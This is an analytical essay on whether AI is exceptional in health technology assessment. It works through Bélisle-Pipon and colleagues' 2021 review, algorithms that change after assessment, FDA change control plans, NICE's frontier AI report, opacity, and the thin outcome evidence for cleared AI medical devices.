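# Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon on whether AI is exceptional in health technology assessment

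## What the 2021 review asked and how it reached its answer

Health technology assessment (HTA) is a structured judgement of how a health technology affects patients, budgets, the organisations that adopt it, and society and its ethical standards. Public bodies carry it out to advise on whether a health system should use and pay for a drug, vaccine, device or piece of software. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the European Medicines Agency decide whether a company may sell a product, based on its safety, efficacy and quality. HTA bodies, which mostly work at the level of a province, region or state, consider which patients and clinics should get the product and who should pay for it.

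Software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye complication of diabetes, illustrates the difference. The FDA approved one such program, which primary care clinics may use. *Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment* (Alami, Lehoux and colleagues, 2020) lists questions that a payer would still have to answer after the FDA's approval. In some countries an ophthalmologist does this screening, so somebody must decide whether a family doctor, a nurse or an optometrist may supervise the software instead. The payer would also have to find out how referral to specialists, waiting times and pay would change.

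Bélisle-Pipon, Couture and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?*, reviewed the literature on how HTA handles AI health technologies, meaning any product used in health care that relies on AI. The title is also their research question, and it presupposes that AI is exceptional. Exceptionalism, in this debate, is the view that a technology differs enough from others to need its own rules or methods of assessment.

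### The authors and their search

Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon is a bioethicist at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, where he directs a laboratory that studies the ethics of AI in health. He came to the field after a physics degree and six years at the drug company Pfizer, according to his staff page, Simon Fraser University's *Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon*.

His co-authors were Vincent Couture of Laval University, Marie-Christine Roy of the Université de Montréal, I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, and Isabelle Ganache and Mireille Goetghebeur of the Institut national d'excellence en santé et en services sociaux (INESSS), Quebec's HTA body. Bélisle-Pipon, Couture and Roy designed the study. Bélisle-Pipon collected and analysed the papers, with help from Couture and Roy, and wrote the first draft. Ganache, Goetghebeur and Cohen supported the analysis and contributed to the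 text. Another colleague at INESSS checked the search strategy, so HTA practitioners were involved from early on.

The team searched five databases (PubMed, Embase, Journals@Ovid, Web of Science and the International HTA database) for papers in English or French from 2016 to 2020. Commentaries and editorials counted alongside original research. The authors chose not to define AI in advance and relied on keywords, among them "machine learning", "chatbot" and "big data". By 27 December 2020 they had 366 records. Bélisle-Pipon and Couture went through the titles and abstracts and threw out 307. Bélisle-Pipon then read the remaining 59 in full and kept 29, taking doubtful cases to Roy. In January 2021 the team added 17 more by snowballing, which means following references from one paper to the next. That made 46 papers, of which 28 discussed what is peculiar about AI in assessment. The authors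 sorted those peculiarities under five headings, their "dimensions" of exceptionalism:

1. Distinctive features: AI health technologies have no agreed definition, and their algorithms may change with use or go out of date.
2. Systemic impacts: a single product can alter practice across a whole health system and reach people who are not ill.
3. Increased expectations: people expect more of AI than it has so far delivered in clinics.
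4. New ethical, social and legal challenges: AI raises problems of bias, privacy, liability and unequal access, and it sits badly with medicine's habit of explaining its decisions.
5. New evaluative constraints: assessors lack suitable data, evidence from real use, and procedures designed for such products.

Of these, changing algorithms are a fact about the technology, inflated expectations are a fact about the people around it, and missing procedures are a fact about the assessors. If AI is hard to assess because HTA bodies have not yet written procedures for it, the same would be true of any new class of product, and the difficulty would end once they wrote them. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues partly concede this, writing that exceptionalist views seem to come as much from the social, cultural and political setting as from the technology itself.

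### Three meanings of "exceptional"

The authors use "exceptional" for at least three different claims and never separate them. AI might differ in kind, with a property no other health technology has. It might differ in degree, with more of a property that others share. Or it might merely be distinct, with features that an assessor has to take into account, as vaccines and hip implants also have.

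They seem to mean a difference in kind when they contrast products that keep learning with drugs, whose formulation, dosage and route of administration stay the same unless somebody seeks a new approval. They also report such a claim from Fenech and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 about AI in cardiac imaging and held that AI is unlike any other health technology. When they discuss evidence, they claim a difference in degree, saying that performance varies more between the test setting and the clinic for AI than for drugs and devices, and that AI is less transparent. By that measure, a drug whose mechanism nobody understands could also count as somewhat opaque.

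Near the end, the authors ask HTA bodies to address the "distinct (without the need for them to be exceptional) characteristics" of AI products. The abstract describes a window of opportunity for HTA agencies to consider AI's "exceptionalism", but the matching sentence in the discussion says they should consider "the broad spectrum of impacts". The abstract therefore presents a stronger thesis than the one the authors end up defending.

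### Whether the argument needs exceptionalism

The authors do not set out their case as premises, but it runs roughly like this:

1. AI health technologies have unusual features. Some change after assessment, for instance, and some produce outputs that nobody can explain.
2. HTA methods assume that products lack these features.
3. A method gives unreliable advice about products that break its assumptions.
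4. So HTA must change.

The case for changing HTA methods does not require AI to be exceptional. If an ordinary device shared every feature on the list, HTA methods would fail for that device too, and the case for changing them would be stronger. Exceptionalism matters only for the further conclusion that AI should have its own rules, separate from those for other products. The authors come close to that conclusion in places, as when they suggest that ethical standards may need a revamp as exceptional as the technology. But their main proposals, repeated assessment over a product's life and closer cooperation between regulators and HTA bodies, would suit any product that changes. They also write that "whether or not exceptionalism proves to be valid, HTA must certainly adapt", which makes clear that their practical advice does not depend on the thesis in the title.

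The argument therefore depends on the premise about HTA methods, for which the review offers little support. The team read papers about AI but did not go through HTA reports or methods guides to see where assessments of AI products had broken down. The one direct sign they offer of a bad fit is that many AI products benefit from a regulator's fast track and never undergo HTA review, most noticeably in the United States. But products that were never assessed are not evidence that assessment fails. The team also acknowledges that the papers they reviewed mostly blur regulation and HTA together, so they could not tell which difficulties belong to which. They call this a "possible limitation", but it is a serious one for a review that asks about HTA in particular.

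Alami and colleagues address the premise more directly. Several of them worked in HTA, including at INESSS, and they used the HTA core model, a shared framework for producing and exchanging assessment findings, to examine AI. They raised many technological, clinical, human, organisational, economic, and legal and ethical questions. Their paper is a viewpoint based on experience and existing literature, and they did not test the framework on a real product. Still, it suggests that HTA's existing categories could accommodate the problems of AI and that assessors mainly lacked evidence, which is somewhat different from what an exceptionalist would expect.

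### What the search was likely to find

In four of the five databases, a paper had to match terms for AI, terms for HTA, and terms for ethics, law, policy, governance, trust and similar matters. In the fifth, the International HTA database, the team searched only for "artificial intelligence". The three-part search would probably have missed a technical assessment that measured an AI product's accuracy and cost, found both acceptable and raised no ethical or policy question. Such papers are also the most likely to treat AI as ordinary, so the filter biases the sample towards exceptionalism.

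The same skew occurs within the sample, since a writer who saw nothing special about AI would have had little reason to discuss its peculiarities. The five dimensions come from the 28 papers that did, and Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues do not report how the other 18 handled the subject.

Calling AI "exceptional" also implies a comparison, but the team ran no parallel search on any other technology, such as gene therapies or medical software without AI. The review's comparisons of AI with drugs therefore rest mostly on what people writing about AI believe about drugs. Some of the papers it cites also cover wider subjects than AI, including digital interventions to change behaviour, precision medicine, digital healthcare services and technology in geriatrics. Where such papers supply the evidence, the features that seem peculiar to AI may be common to digital health as a whole.

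Then there is the question of how many independent voices the sample holds. Cohen co-wrote several of the papers that carry the most weight:

- The review's opening statement of why AI differs from traditional technologies (it keeps learning, it could be everywhere in a health system, its recommendations are opaque) comes from a 2020 paper by Gerke, Babic, Evgeniou and Cohen. So does the claim that AI carries more risk and less certainty in real use.
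- The warning that a locked algorithm, one that does not change with use, is not thereby safer cites a 2019 paper by the same four.
- The boldest comparison in the article, that AI's effects on health care will be "far greater than that of drugs and medical devices", has two citations behind it. One is that 2019 paper and the other is a 2018 paper by Vayena, Blasimme and Cohen.

Scholars often cite their own work, and according to the statement of contributions in Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues, Cohen did not help collect the papers. The declaration of interests covers Cohen's consulting and advisory roles for companies but does not mention this overlap. Readers who take the review as a survey of what the field thinks should know that on these points it is partly reporting Cohen's own views.

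Similarly, six of the papers in the results section come from a single 2020 issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics*. One is a long article by Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner on the ethics of machine learning in health care, and the other five are only three or four pages each. The slogan that exceptional technologies require exceptional ethics comes from one of these short pieces. Because the six papers belong to one exchange, they are weaker evidence of agreement than six papers that reached the same view separately.

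### The authors' own doubts

Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues noticed that no author in their sample clearly called AI unexceptional, but they did not take this as proof that AI is exceptional. They suggest that hype about AI was still too strong for the contrary view to have been published. They add that researchers have little incentive to publish a paper saying that nothing is new, and that AI products may have been too recent for HTA to have dealt with all their aspects. Two papers in the sample did qualify the exceptionalist view, because AI shares some of its problems with existing health technologies.

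The contrary view did exist outside the sample. In *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, an interview study, researchers who worked with these methods described AI as neither new nor especially exciting. One called machine learning "a bit of a step forward in a continuum", and another thought AI was largely a rebranding of mathematics and statistics. They used AI as a research tool and did not have to decide whether a hospital should buy it, so their views do not settle the question for HTA. But they do support the suspicion, raised in the 2021 review, that the contrary view was missing from its sample partly because of who writes on this topic.

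Their other reason for caution is that scholars were debating whether genetics was exceptional twenty years before the review. Evans (2023), in *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them*, presents that debate as a warning. In 1991, as the Human Genome Project was starting, a US federal task force began deliberations that led to the belief that genetic tests needed different oversight from other laboratory tests. Some scholars feared that the genome held knowledge too dangerous for untrained users. As scientists learned more about the tests' abilities and limits, they found that genetic tests resembled many other diagnostic tests, and the case for special treatment weakened. Evans concludes that those who claim an exception for AI should state precisely what warrants it.

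Bélisle-Pipon and his co-authors think AI exceptionalism may lose support as genetic exceptionalism did, and they add nanotechnology as another precedent. But they conflate two reasons people might abandon such a view. Genetic exceptionalism lost support because the facts went against it. They also predict that if AI does transform health care, people will get used to it and stop calling it exceptional, which would not show that the original worry was mistaken. An algorithm that changes after assessment will keep changing however familiar it becomes, so on that point the comparison with genetics is less reassuring than it seems.

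What follows such debates may be more useful to know than who wins them. *The role of exceptionalism in the evolution of bioethical regulation*, which looks at HIV and genetic screening, concludes that the idea of exceptionalism shapes the early stage of discussion and that later stages focus on particular exceptions within detailed procedures. By that pattern, HTA bodies would end up arguing about which clauses in their procedures need exceptions for particular kinds of algorithm.

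### Health care as the exception

The authors also suggest that health care, rather than AI, may be the exception. They call it possibly the most regulated sector in which AI has been used so far, and say that no other sector has an assessment process as broad and systematic as HTA. Evans similarly asks analysts to work out whether a problem comes from the AI or from conditions that existed before it. *Healthcare exceptionalism in patient perspectives on AI* puts the question to the public, reasoning that if people see no fundamental difference between AI in health care and AI elsewhere, major changes to its governance may be unnecessary.

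The reversal explains well why a software company finds HTA so strange and demanding, but it cannot explain why HTA bodies would find AI stranger than drugs. The same assessors evaluate both in the same health system, so any difference between AI and drugs has to come from something other than the setting.

The authors do not settle their main question, whether AI is exceptional in health technology assessment. "It may be too early to be decisive on this issue", they write, although the literature they reviewed seems to them to lean towards exceptionalism.

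Critics have since argued openly against AI exceptionalism. *Regulating Information as Medicine* (2024), on the FDA's oversight of clinical decision software, calls it a false urgency that tempts regulators to stretch old powers over new products. But the paper objects to central regulators and recommends close oversight at the point of use, which is nearer to an HTA body's work than to the FDA's. Bélisle-Pipon and his co-authors had also wondered whether one marketing authorisation for a whole product makes sense when so much depends on where people use it. In *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, AI exceptionalism means holding AI to higher standards than human clinicians. Participants in that study worried about the drawbacks of doing so in an overstretched National Health Service, where AI could take over low-risk tasks and leave the harder cases to specialists.

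Two of the review's authors have returned to parts of the question. Cohen (2023) argued in *What Should ChatGPT Mean for Bioethics?* that many of the issues ChatGPT raises resemble those of medical AI already in use. His argument leaves open how either kind of AI compares with drugs. Bélisle-Pipon's later publications focus more on chatbots, consent and voice data, but Simon Fraser University still lists as one of his research topics whether HTA can keep pace with systems that keep learning.

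## Algorithms that change after they have been assessed

Changing algorithms make the best case for treating AI as different, of the features listed in the 2021 review. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues distinguish two types of algorithm. A locked algorithm always gives the same output for the same input and does not change through use, so it resembles a drug with a fixed formula. An adaptive algorithm, which they also call "unlocked", changes as it processes new data, so the same scan might get one result in March and another in September.

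The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance for companies that intend to modify their AI devices, describes a range from devices that change once a year or less, which the FDA regards as primarily locked, to devices that adapt continuously. Many products fall in between. Some changes reach every copy of a product, while others are specific to a hospital or even a patient, so two hospitals could own the same product and get different answers from it.

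### Why one assessment assumes a fixed product

An HTA body's advice usually rests on a chain like this:

1. Researchers test a product on patients or on stored records.
2. Assessors use the results to estimate what the product would add to current care, and at what cost.
3. The HTA body advises the health system to use it, perhaps only for certain patients.
4. Hospitals buy whatever the vendor is selling under that name, sometimes years later.

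The test results support the purchase only if the hospitals get a product that works like the one the researchers tested. Assessors rarely have to think about this with drugs, because the manufacturer must keep making the same substance. But an adaptive algorithm can change after testing, and by the time hospitals buy it, its accuracy may differ from what the researchers measured. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues warn that such an algorithm can start producing new results without its users' knowledge, and that somebody must therefore keep re-evaluating its safety.

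An algorithm that improves after assessment also causes trouble, because an HTA body that rejected a mediocre early version may now be keeping a good product from patients.

### Why locking an algorithm does not make it safe

Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues argue that solving this problem by allowing only locked algorithms would not in itself make products safer, and could make them more harmful. In their view, an algorithm may begin to go out of date as soon as its maker locks it, because medical knowledge changes while the algorithm keeps applying what it learned from old data. It also consistently repeats any bias in those data, and hospitals may use it on patients unlike those in the training data.

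The argument draws on *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019), which Cohen co-wrote. Babic, Gerke and colleagues hold that the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms misses the main risks of medical AI. Two of the risks they name come from changes in the world around the algorithm. In covariate shift, the patients change, for example because a clinic starts to see older people. In concept drift, the link between the data and the disease changes, so a pattern that used to indicate illness no longer does. Both can make a locked algorithm perform worse even though its code has not changed, which is why they recommend continuously monitoring how such systems perform.

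This argument is persuasive, but it weakens the case for exceptionalism, because other fixed products also go out of date. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic while its formula stays the same, and nobody concludes that antibiotics need their own branch of HTA. The review also gives no figures on whether locked or adaptive products do more harm in practice, and it lists risks of adaptive products too, including greater exposure to cyber-attacks. Its conclusion that "locked" should not be taken to mean "safe" is sound, but it does not follow that adaptive products are the better choice.

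### The update problem

If a locked algorithm goes out of date, someone has to update or replace it. In their 2021 review, Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues call the resulting cost and risk the update problem, and they describe it as falling mainly on hospitals. The name can cause confusion because Babic and colleagues had already used it for a regulator's choice between authorising only the version it examined and letting the algorithm adapt.

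Buyers may expect a product sold as self-improving to need no further spending, but updates can be expensive. A hospital in a poorer region, or in a recession, may decide to keep running the old version. Its patients then get less benefit than expected in the original assessment, and some may come to harm. The authors do not name a hospital where this happened or give a price for an update, so this is better read as a plausible risk than as a finding.

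They add that a bad algorithm may be harder to withdraw than a bad drug. Recalling a drug is difficult, but people can see the boxes on the shelf. Software is less visible, and a hospital may have embedded it in computer systems that staff depend on every day. The difficulty depends on how the software is installed. If it runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor could quickly switch it off everywhere, which no drug company can do with pills already in people's homes. But a hospital using software delivered this way may also receive updates it never asked for.

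### An invented case

In this invented example, a vendor sells a tool that flags possible lung cancer on chest X-rays. A flagged patient gets a CT scan the same day. A radiologist still reads every X-ray within a week and, for simplicity, catches every cancer the tool missed. An HTA body assesses version 1 in this role and recommends it. The vendor later releases version 2 under the same name. Then a hospital short of radiologists stops having them read the X-rays the tool has not flagged.

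| Per 1,000 X-rays, 20 of them showing cancer | Version 1, as assessed | Version 2, same role | Version 2, new role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| False alarms | 49 | 98 | 98 |
| Same-day CT scans | 65 | 116 | 116 |
| Cancers not flagged | 4, found within a week | 2, found within a week | 2, which nobody looks for |

After the update, the assessment only partly applies. The comparison with ordinary care and the price of a scan still hold, but the hospital now pays for 51 more scans per 1,000 X-rays so that two more patients hear their diagnosis a few days sooner. The vendor can truthfully advertise version 2 as better at finding cancer, but a payer might still judge it worse value. Assessors could quickly correct their estimate if someone gave them the new accuracy figures. Otherwise, the hospital would see only a rise in CT scans and might look for the cause elsewhere.

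After the change of role, the assessment no longer applies. The assessors treated a missed cancer as a delay of up to a week, because a radiologist was going to look at the X-ray anyway. Now the delay could be months. The hospital also avoids reading 884 of every 1,000 X-rays, a benefit the assessors never valued. The algorithm did not change at this step, so locking it would have made no difference.

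### Was the problem only a prospect?

Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues themselves report that most of the AI products the FDA had approved were locked, meaning they did not keep learning from patients. An easy objection is that HTA bodies in 2021 could therefore have carried on as usual and dealt with adaptive products when they arrived.

The facts behind this objection have changed less than one might expect. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a 2026 paper on AI in gynaecological cancer, still described most medical AI systems in use as effectively locked. China's regulator does not allow a device to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A company there must apply again if retraining a product on new data changes its performance by a statistically significant amount. This threshold is awkward because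 statistical significance depends on the size of the test, so a trivial change can require a new application and a change that matters can be missed.

But a product can change without learning from its patients. Hill, Pulsford and colleagues make this point in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment*, a February 2026 report for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), England's HTA body. They belong to NICE's Decision Support Unit, a research group at the University of Sheffield that NICE commissions for advice on methods.

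The report is about "frontier AI", which Hill and colleagues define by how the technology behaves. An AI technology qualifies if its effects on care, cost and risk depend on how people set it up, connect it and oversee it, and if it can change in ways that matter after hospitals start using it. Such a technology behaves "less like a fixed product and more like an evolving service". Elsewhere, "frontier AI" usually means the most capable models.

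Their main example is a clinical copilot, an assistant within the electronic patient record that summarises a patient's history, drafts notes and prepares follow-up actions. Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, has built such tools into its products. What the copilot does depends on which records it can read, its standing instructions, its safety controls and whether a clinician must approve its output. The vendor or the hospital can change any of these, often remotely, without changing the underlying model.

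The copilot therefore fits neither of the review's definitions. It may never learn from its patients, so it is not adaptive, but it can give different outputs for the same input, so it is not locked either. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* similarly finds that the distinction between locked and adaptive fails for systems that draw on outside sources of knowledge. By 2026, algorithms were changing after assessment, as the review had worried they would, but mostly in ways that its terms did not cover.

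### Evidence decay, and which problems are new

Hill and colleagues call the consequence "evidence decay". A good study remains correct about the version of the product it tested, but it loses relevance once the product changes and hospitals no longer use that version.

All evidence ages to some extent. A drug trial becomes less useful as rival treatments improve or as doctors prescribe the drug to different patients, and NICE has long had to deal with this. With frontier AI, the product itself also changes, and it may do so without a new version number, which makes it hard to say when a change is big enough to reopen an assessment. A threshold that is too strict gives vendors a reason to make changes quietly, while one that is too loose means a product can lose its value without anyone checking.

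The report then sorts the problems of frontier AI into new and familiar ones. The familiar group is large:

- good technical scores that do not turn into benefits for patients
- uncertainty about what to compare the product with
- results that may not carry over from one hospital to another
- effects that depend on how staff respond

NICE already faces all of these problems with screening programmes, diagnostic tests and reorganised services, though frontier AI can make them worse. The new problems all arise because AI changes over time, which the authors consider its central distinguishing feature. They include defining what NICE has actually assessed, keeping the evidence current, and deciding who is responsible for changes after purchase.

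This sorting is more useful than the review's five dimensions because it shows an HTA body which of its methods to keep. But Hill and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how much the new problems differ from old ones. They call the uncertainty different in kind, yet they also compare it with reorganised services, where small differences in delivery can alter the results even though the service keeps its name. In that comparison they say only that AI changes more often and less visibly, which is a difference of degree. That difference may still justify new procedures, since a review process that copes with one change every five years could fail with one a month.

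The report does not extend its argument to all AI. It describes, as a contrast, a locked tool installed on a hospital's own computers that gives a yes-or-no result on whether a chest X-ray shows a suspected collapsed lung. Its updates are rare and controlled. Hill and colleagues would not usually class this as frontier AI, and they expect evidence about it to remain valid under standard HTA assumptions. The risks that Babic and colleagues describe would still apply to it, but NICE's existing methods allow for changing patients and practice. The Decision Support Unit's case for new methods therefore covers products that keep changing, which excludes plenty of medical AI.

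### Changes that the regulator has approved in advance

Regulators have begun to deal with change by approving it before it happens. A predetermined change control plan is a document in which a manufacturer sets out the changes it expects to make to a product. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for three parts:

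- a description of each planned change
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing it
- an assessment of its benefits and risks

The FDA reviews the plan along with the product. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

The 2024 edition gives more detail on what a plan may include. A company might plan to retrain its algorithm on more data, or to accept images from another make of scanner. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific, testable changes, which must keep the product within its intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning". The FDA will consider automatic updates, preferably with limits on how much they can change. Manufacturers should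 tell users that a plan exists and what has changed under it, for instance through a version history.

Companies are using these plans, though most products do not have one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024, about 17 per cent, had a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, a locked product that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, received an update under its plan without a new FDA application. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original, and its makers compared the two versions across subgroups of patients to check that the new one was no worse.

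That is a sensible test for a regulator judging safety, but a body judging value needs to know more. In the invented case, version 1 flags 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 95 per cent of healthy patients, while version 2 flags 90 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy patients. If the plan required at least 75 and 85 per cent respectively, both versions would pass, although version 2 sends nearly 80 per cent more people for CT scans. The vendor could also raise its price without breaching the plan.

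Other changes fall outside these plans. The FDA's plans cover only changes that would otherwise need a new application. Manufacturers record smaller ones in their own files, where an HTA body may not see them accumulate. A plan also governs the manufacturer, not the hospital. In the invented case, the vendor could not have used its plan to make the tool the only reader of an X-ray, but the hospital did so by changing its own routine.

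Some of the products that change most may have no such plan, because the FDA's guidance covers only software that counts as a medical device. Hill and colleagues note that developers' generative AI products, such as tools that draft clinical notes, are mostly digital tools rather than medical devices. They suggest that NICE ask for an equivalent plan where no formal one exists. NICE would use the plan to work out which changes could make its advice out of date. It would not approve the plan or rule on safety, which is the UK regulator's job.

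## Opaque algorithms and the evidence that assessors need

An assessor who knows exactly which version of a product a hospital will use may still be unable to explain why it gave a patient a particular result. This difficulty, called opacity, is especially a problem with deep learning, in which a program works through many labelled examples and adjusts its internal weights until its answers match the labels. The developers can list every weight, but a doctor could not use that list to explain the result to a patient.

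Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues treat opacity as one source of exceptionalism. They argue that medicine expects clinicians to explain their decisions, but many algorithms give results that nobody can explain. This makes the results harder for clinicians and patients to accept and for regulators to judge. It is also unclear who is accountable to the patient when such a result causes harm.

### London's objection

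The philosopher Alex John London had argued in 2019 that medicine itself often fails to meet this standard. Doctors kept using aspirin and lithium because the drugs helped, even though they didn't know how either one worked. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before learning its mechanism, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain.

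London also describes a case in which a plausible explanation did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. London therefore wants the use of algorithms to be justified by tests on specific tasks, including prospective trials against ordinary care. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" if they are less accurate and miss more disease.

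Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues list London's paper among the discussions that their sample had not addressed. This is a serious gap, because HTA bodies already judge treatments by their results, much as London recommends, and would not reject lithium because its mechanism is not known.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. One of London's critics points out that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which facts about the patient went into the decision, and can hold back if the patient is unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can make the same check on an opaque algorithm by comparing the patient with the people in its training data, but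 they accept that opaque algorithms should not make decisions on their own.

*"Just" accuracy?* gives a different reply, arguing that fair procedure requires an explanation when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources, however accurate the system is. This is a good reason to treat a tool that ranks patients for treatment more strictly than one that measures a tumour, but it does not support a general rule for medical AI.

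It is also unclear how much demanding explanations would achieve. Cohen, one of the review's authors, was the senior author of an article that questioned the benefits of explainable AI. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises the article. Explainable AI, as the article uses the term, adds a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one, but the opaque model still makes the decisions. An HTA body that insisted on an explanation might therefore receive a readable account of the simpler model rather than of the one used on patients.

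### Not knowing what was tested

An assessor may also not know which version of a product the researchers tested, on which patients, or what data the developers trained it on. This differs from not knowing the reasoning behind an algorithm's output, although the two problems often go by similar names. In *Suitability of the Current Health Technology Assessment*, Farah, Borget and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two by using "explainability" for the reasoning behind an output and "transparency" for disclosure of training data, methods and limitations.

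Not knowing which software version was tested can ruin an assessment, even when no one is concerned with how the algorithm produces its results. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of a tuberculosis program on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tested positive for the disease. The program gives each X-ray an abnormality score, and a screening team sends everyone who scores above a chosen threshold for a laboratory test.

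At a threshold of 0.217, the older version had a sensitivity (the share of sick people it flags) of 90.4 per cent and a specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) of 45.8 per cent. At the same threshold, the newer version had a higher sensitivity, 96.4 per cent, but a specificity of only 23.1 per cent. A team that installed the update without changing the threshold would have ordered 570 more laboratory tests to find 17 more cases. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.480, the two versions performed about equally. Most of these people had X-rays that a radiologist had already marked as suspicious, so both specificities would probably be higher in ordinary screening. An assessor could have prevented the problem with the update by asking for the version number and the threshold.

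Knowing the data matters just as much. London discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average. The prediction fitted the records because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care had kept many alive. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care would have put patients with asthma in danger. Doctors can spot this kind of problem more easily in a model they can read, which supports London's critics. But the danger came from information missing from the records, and a full explanation of the network's calculations would not have supplied that information.

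Companies often publish very little of this information:

- Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices that it had cleared by July 2023. Nearly half (46.7 per cent) gave no study design, and 95.5 per cent did not describe the demographics of the people studied.
- Among the devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, fewer than a fifth of the summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.
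- Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, put 55 questions about development, testing and ethics to the public documents on 14 AI radiology products sold in Europe. The median product scored 29.1 per cent. Only five disclosed where their training data came from.

These counts cover only public documents, and Fehr and colleagues spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website. Companies may have told regulators much more, and an HTA body can ask for the files that regulators received.

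Not knowing what was tested hinders an assessor more than not knowing how the algorithm works. Without knowing which version was tested, on which patients and at what threshold, nobody can estimate a product's effect on a health system or its cost. With those details, an assessor can judge an opaque product much as one judges lithium. An HTA body can also obtain them by refusing to start until the vendor supplies them, whereas no vendor can make a deep network simple on request. Any manufacturer can withhold details of its tests, so this problem gives little support to AI exceptionalism.

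### Does accuracy carry over to the clinic?

London's comparison with drugs has a weakness, because the results of a drug trial may carry over to other hospitals better than those of an AI trial. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues also think that results carry over less well for AI. Drawing on *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020), they give three causes: the technology, the place where people use it, and the people themselves, who reason badly with the probabilities that an algorithm gives them.

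One of the papers that Blackman and Veerapen reviewed describes a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that had beaten specialists during its development, but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures come from the quality of the algorithm and its training data, which open development would reveal. That seems only partly right, since the fault here was the lighting, which a trial in similar clinics would have exposed but an explanation of the program's outputs would not.

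Some of the apparent decline between test and clinic is arithmetic. In this invented example, a test's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent. A specialist clinic uses the test on a group of patients, 10 per cent of whom have the disease, and a screening programme then uses it on a group in which 2 per cent do. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct.

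| Per 1,000 people tested | Specialist clinic | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct positive results | 90 | 18 |
| False positive results | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 180, or 50% | 18 of 116, or about 16% |

The test works equally well in both places, but a positive result is much less likely to indicate disease in the screening programme. Fewer than one in six follow-up appointments there would find disease, when a payer might have expected half to.

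The same would happen with a blood test or a radiologist, so the example does not show that AI is exceptional. That would take evidence that sensitivity and specificity themselves vary more from place to place with AI than with other tests. Such variation would matter, because if specificity also fell to 80 per cent in the screening programme, the predictive value would drop to about 8 per cent. But Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues give no figures comparing this variation in AI and other diagnostic tests. The comparison with drugs is also a little unfair, because a drug acts on the body directly, while a diagnostic test helps only if somebody acts well on the result.

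### The AI chasm

The AI chasm is the gap between the many AI products that look promising in tests and the few that succeed in clinical use. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues want HTA bodies to help close it. They say most studies give assessors evidence of technical performance but neglect the clinic, its staff and how they would use the product. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a systematic review of AI for lung cancer screening, found that even the accuracy studies were weak. Almost all had faults in key elements such as how the researchers chose patients or established who had the disease.

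A recent count suggests that little is known about how AI medical devices affect patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. They found the registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could easily have missed trials that began after a device reached the market. The true numbers are probably higher, but they would have to be many times higher to be reassuring.

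This is a count of missing evidence, not failed products, and most of the 1,357 devices may be useful. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe one clear failure, a sepsis warning system from Epic that more than half of US hospitals had installed. It missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients.

The lack of evidence is only partly due to AI. Nearly all the devices that Lin and colleagues studied came through the FDA's 510(k) route, which lets a company show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA also uses this route for devices without AI, and does not require independent clinical evidence for each new device. Hill and colleagues noted that HTA bodies are already familiar with this gap from other technologies.

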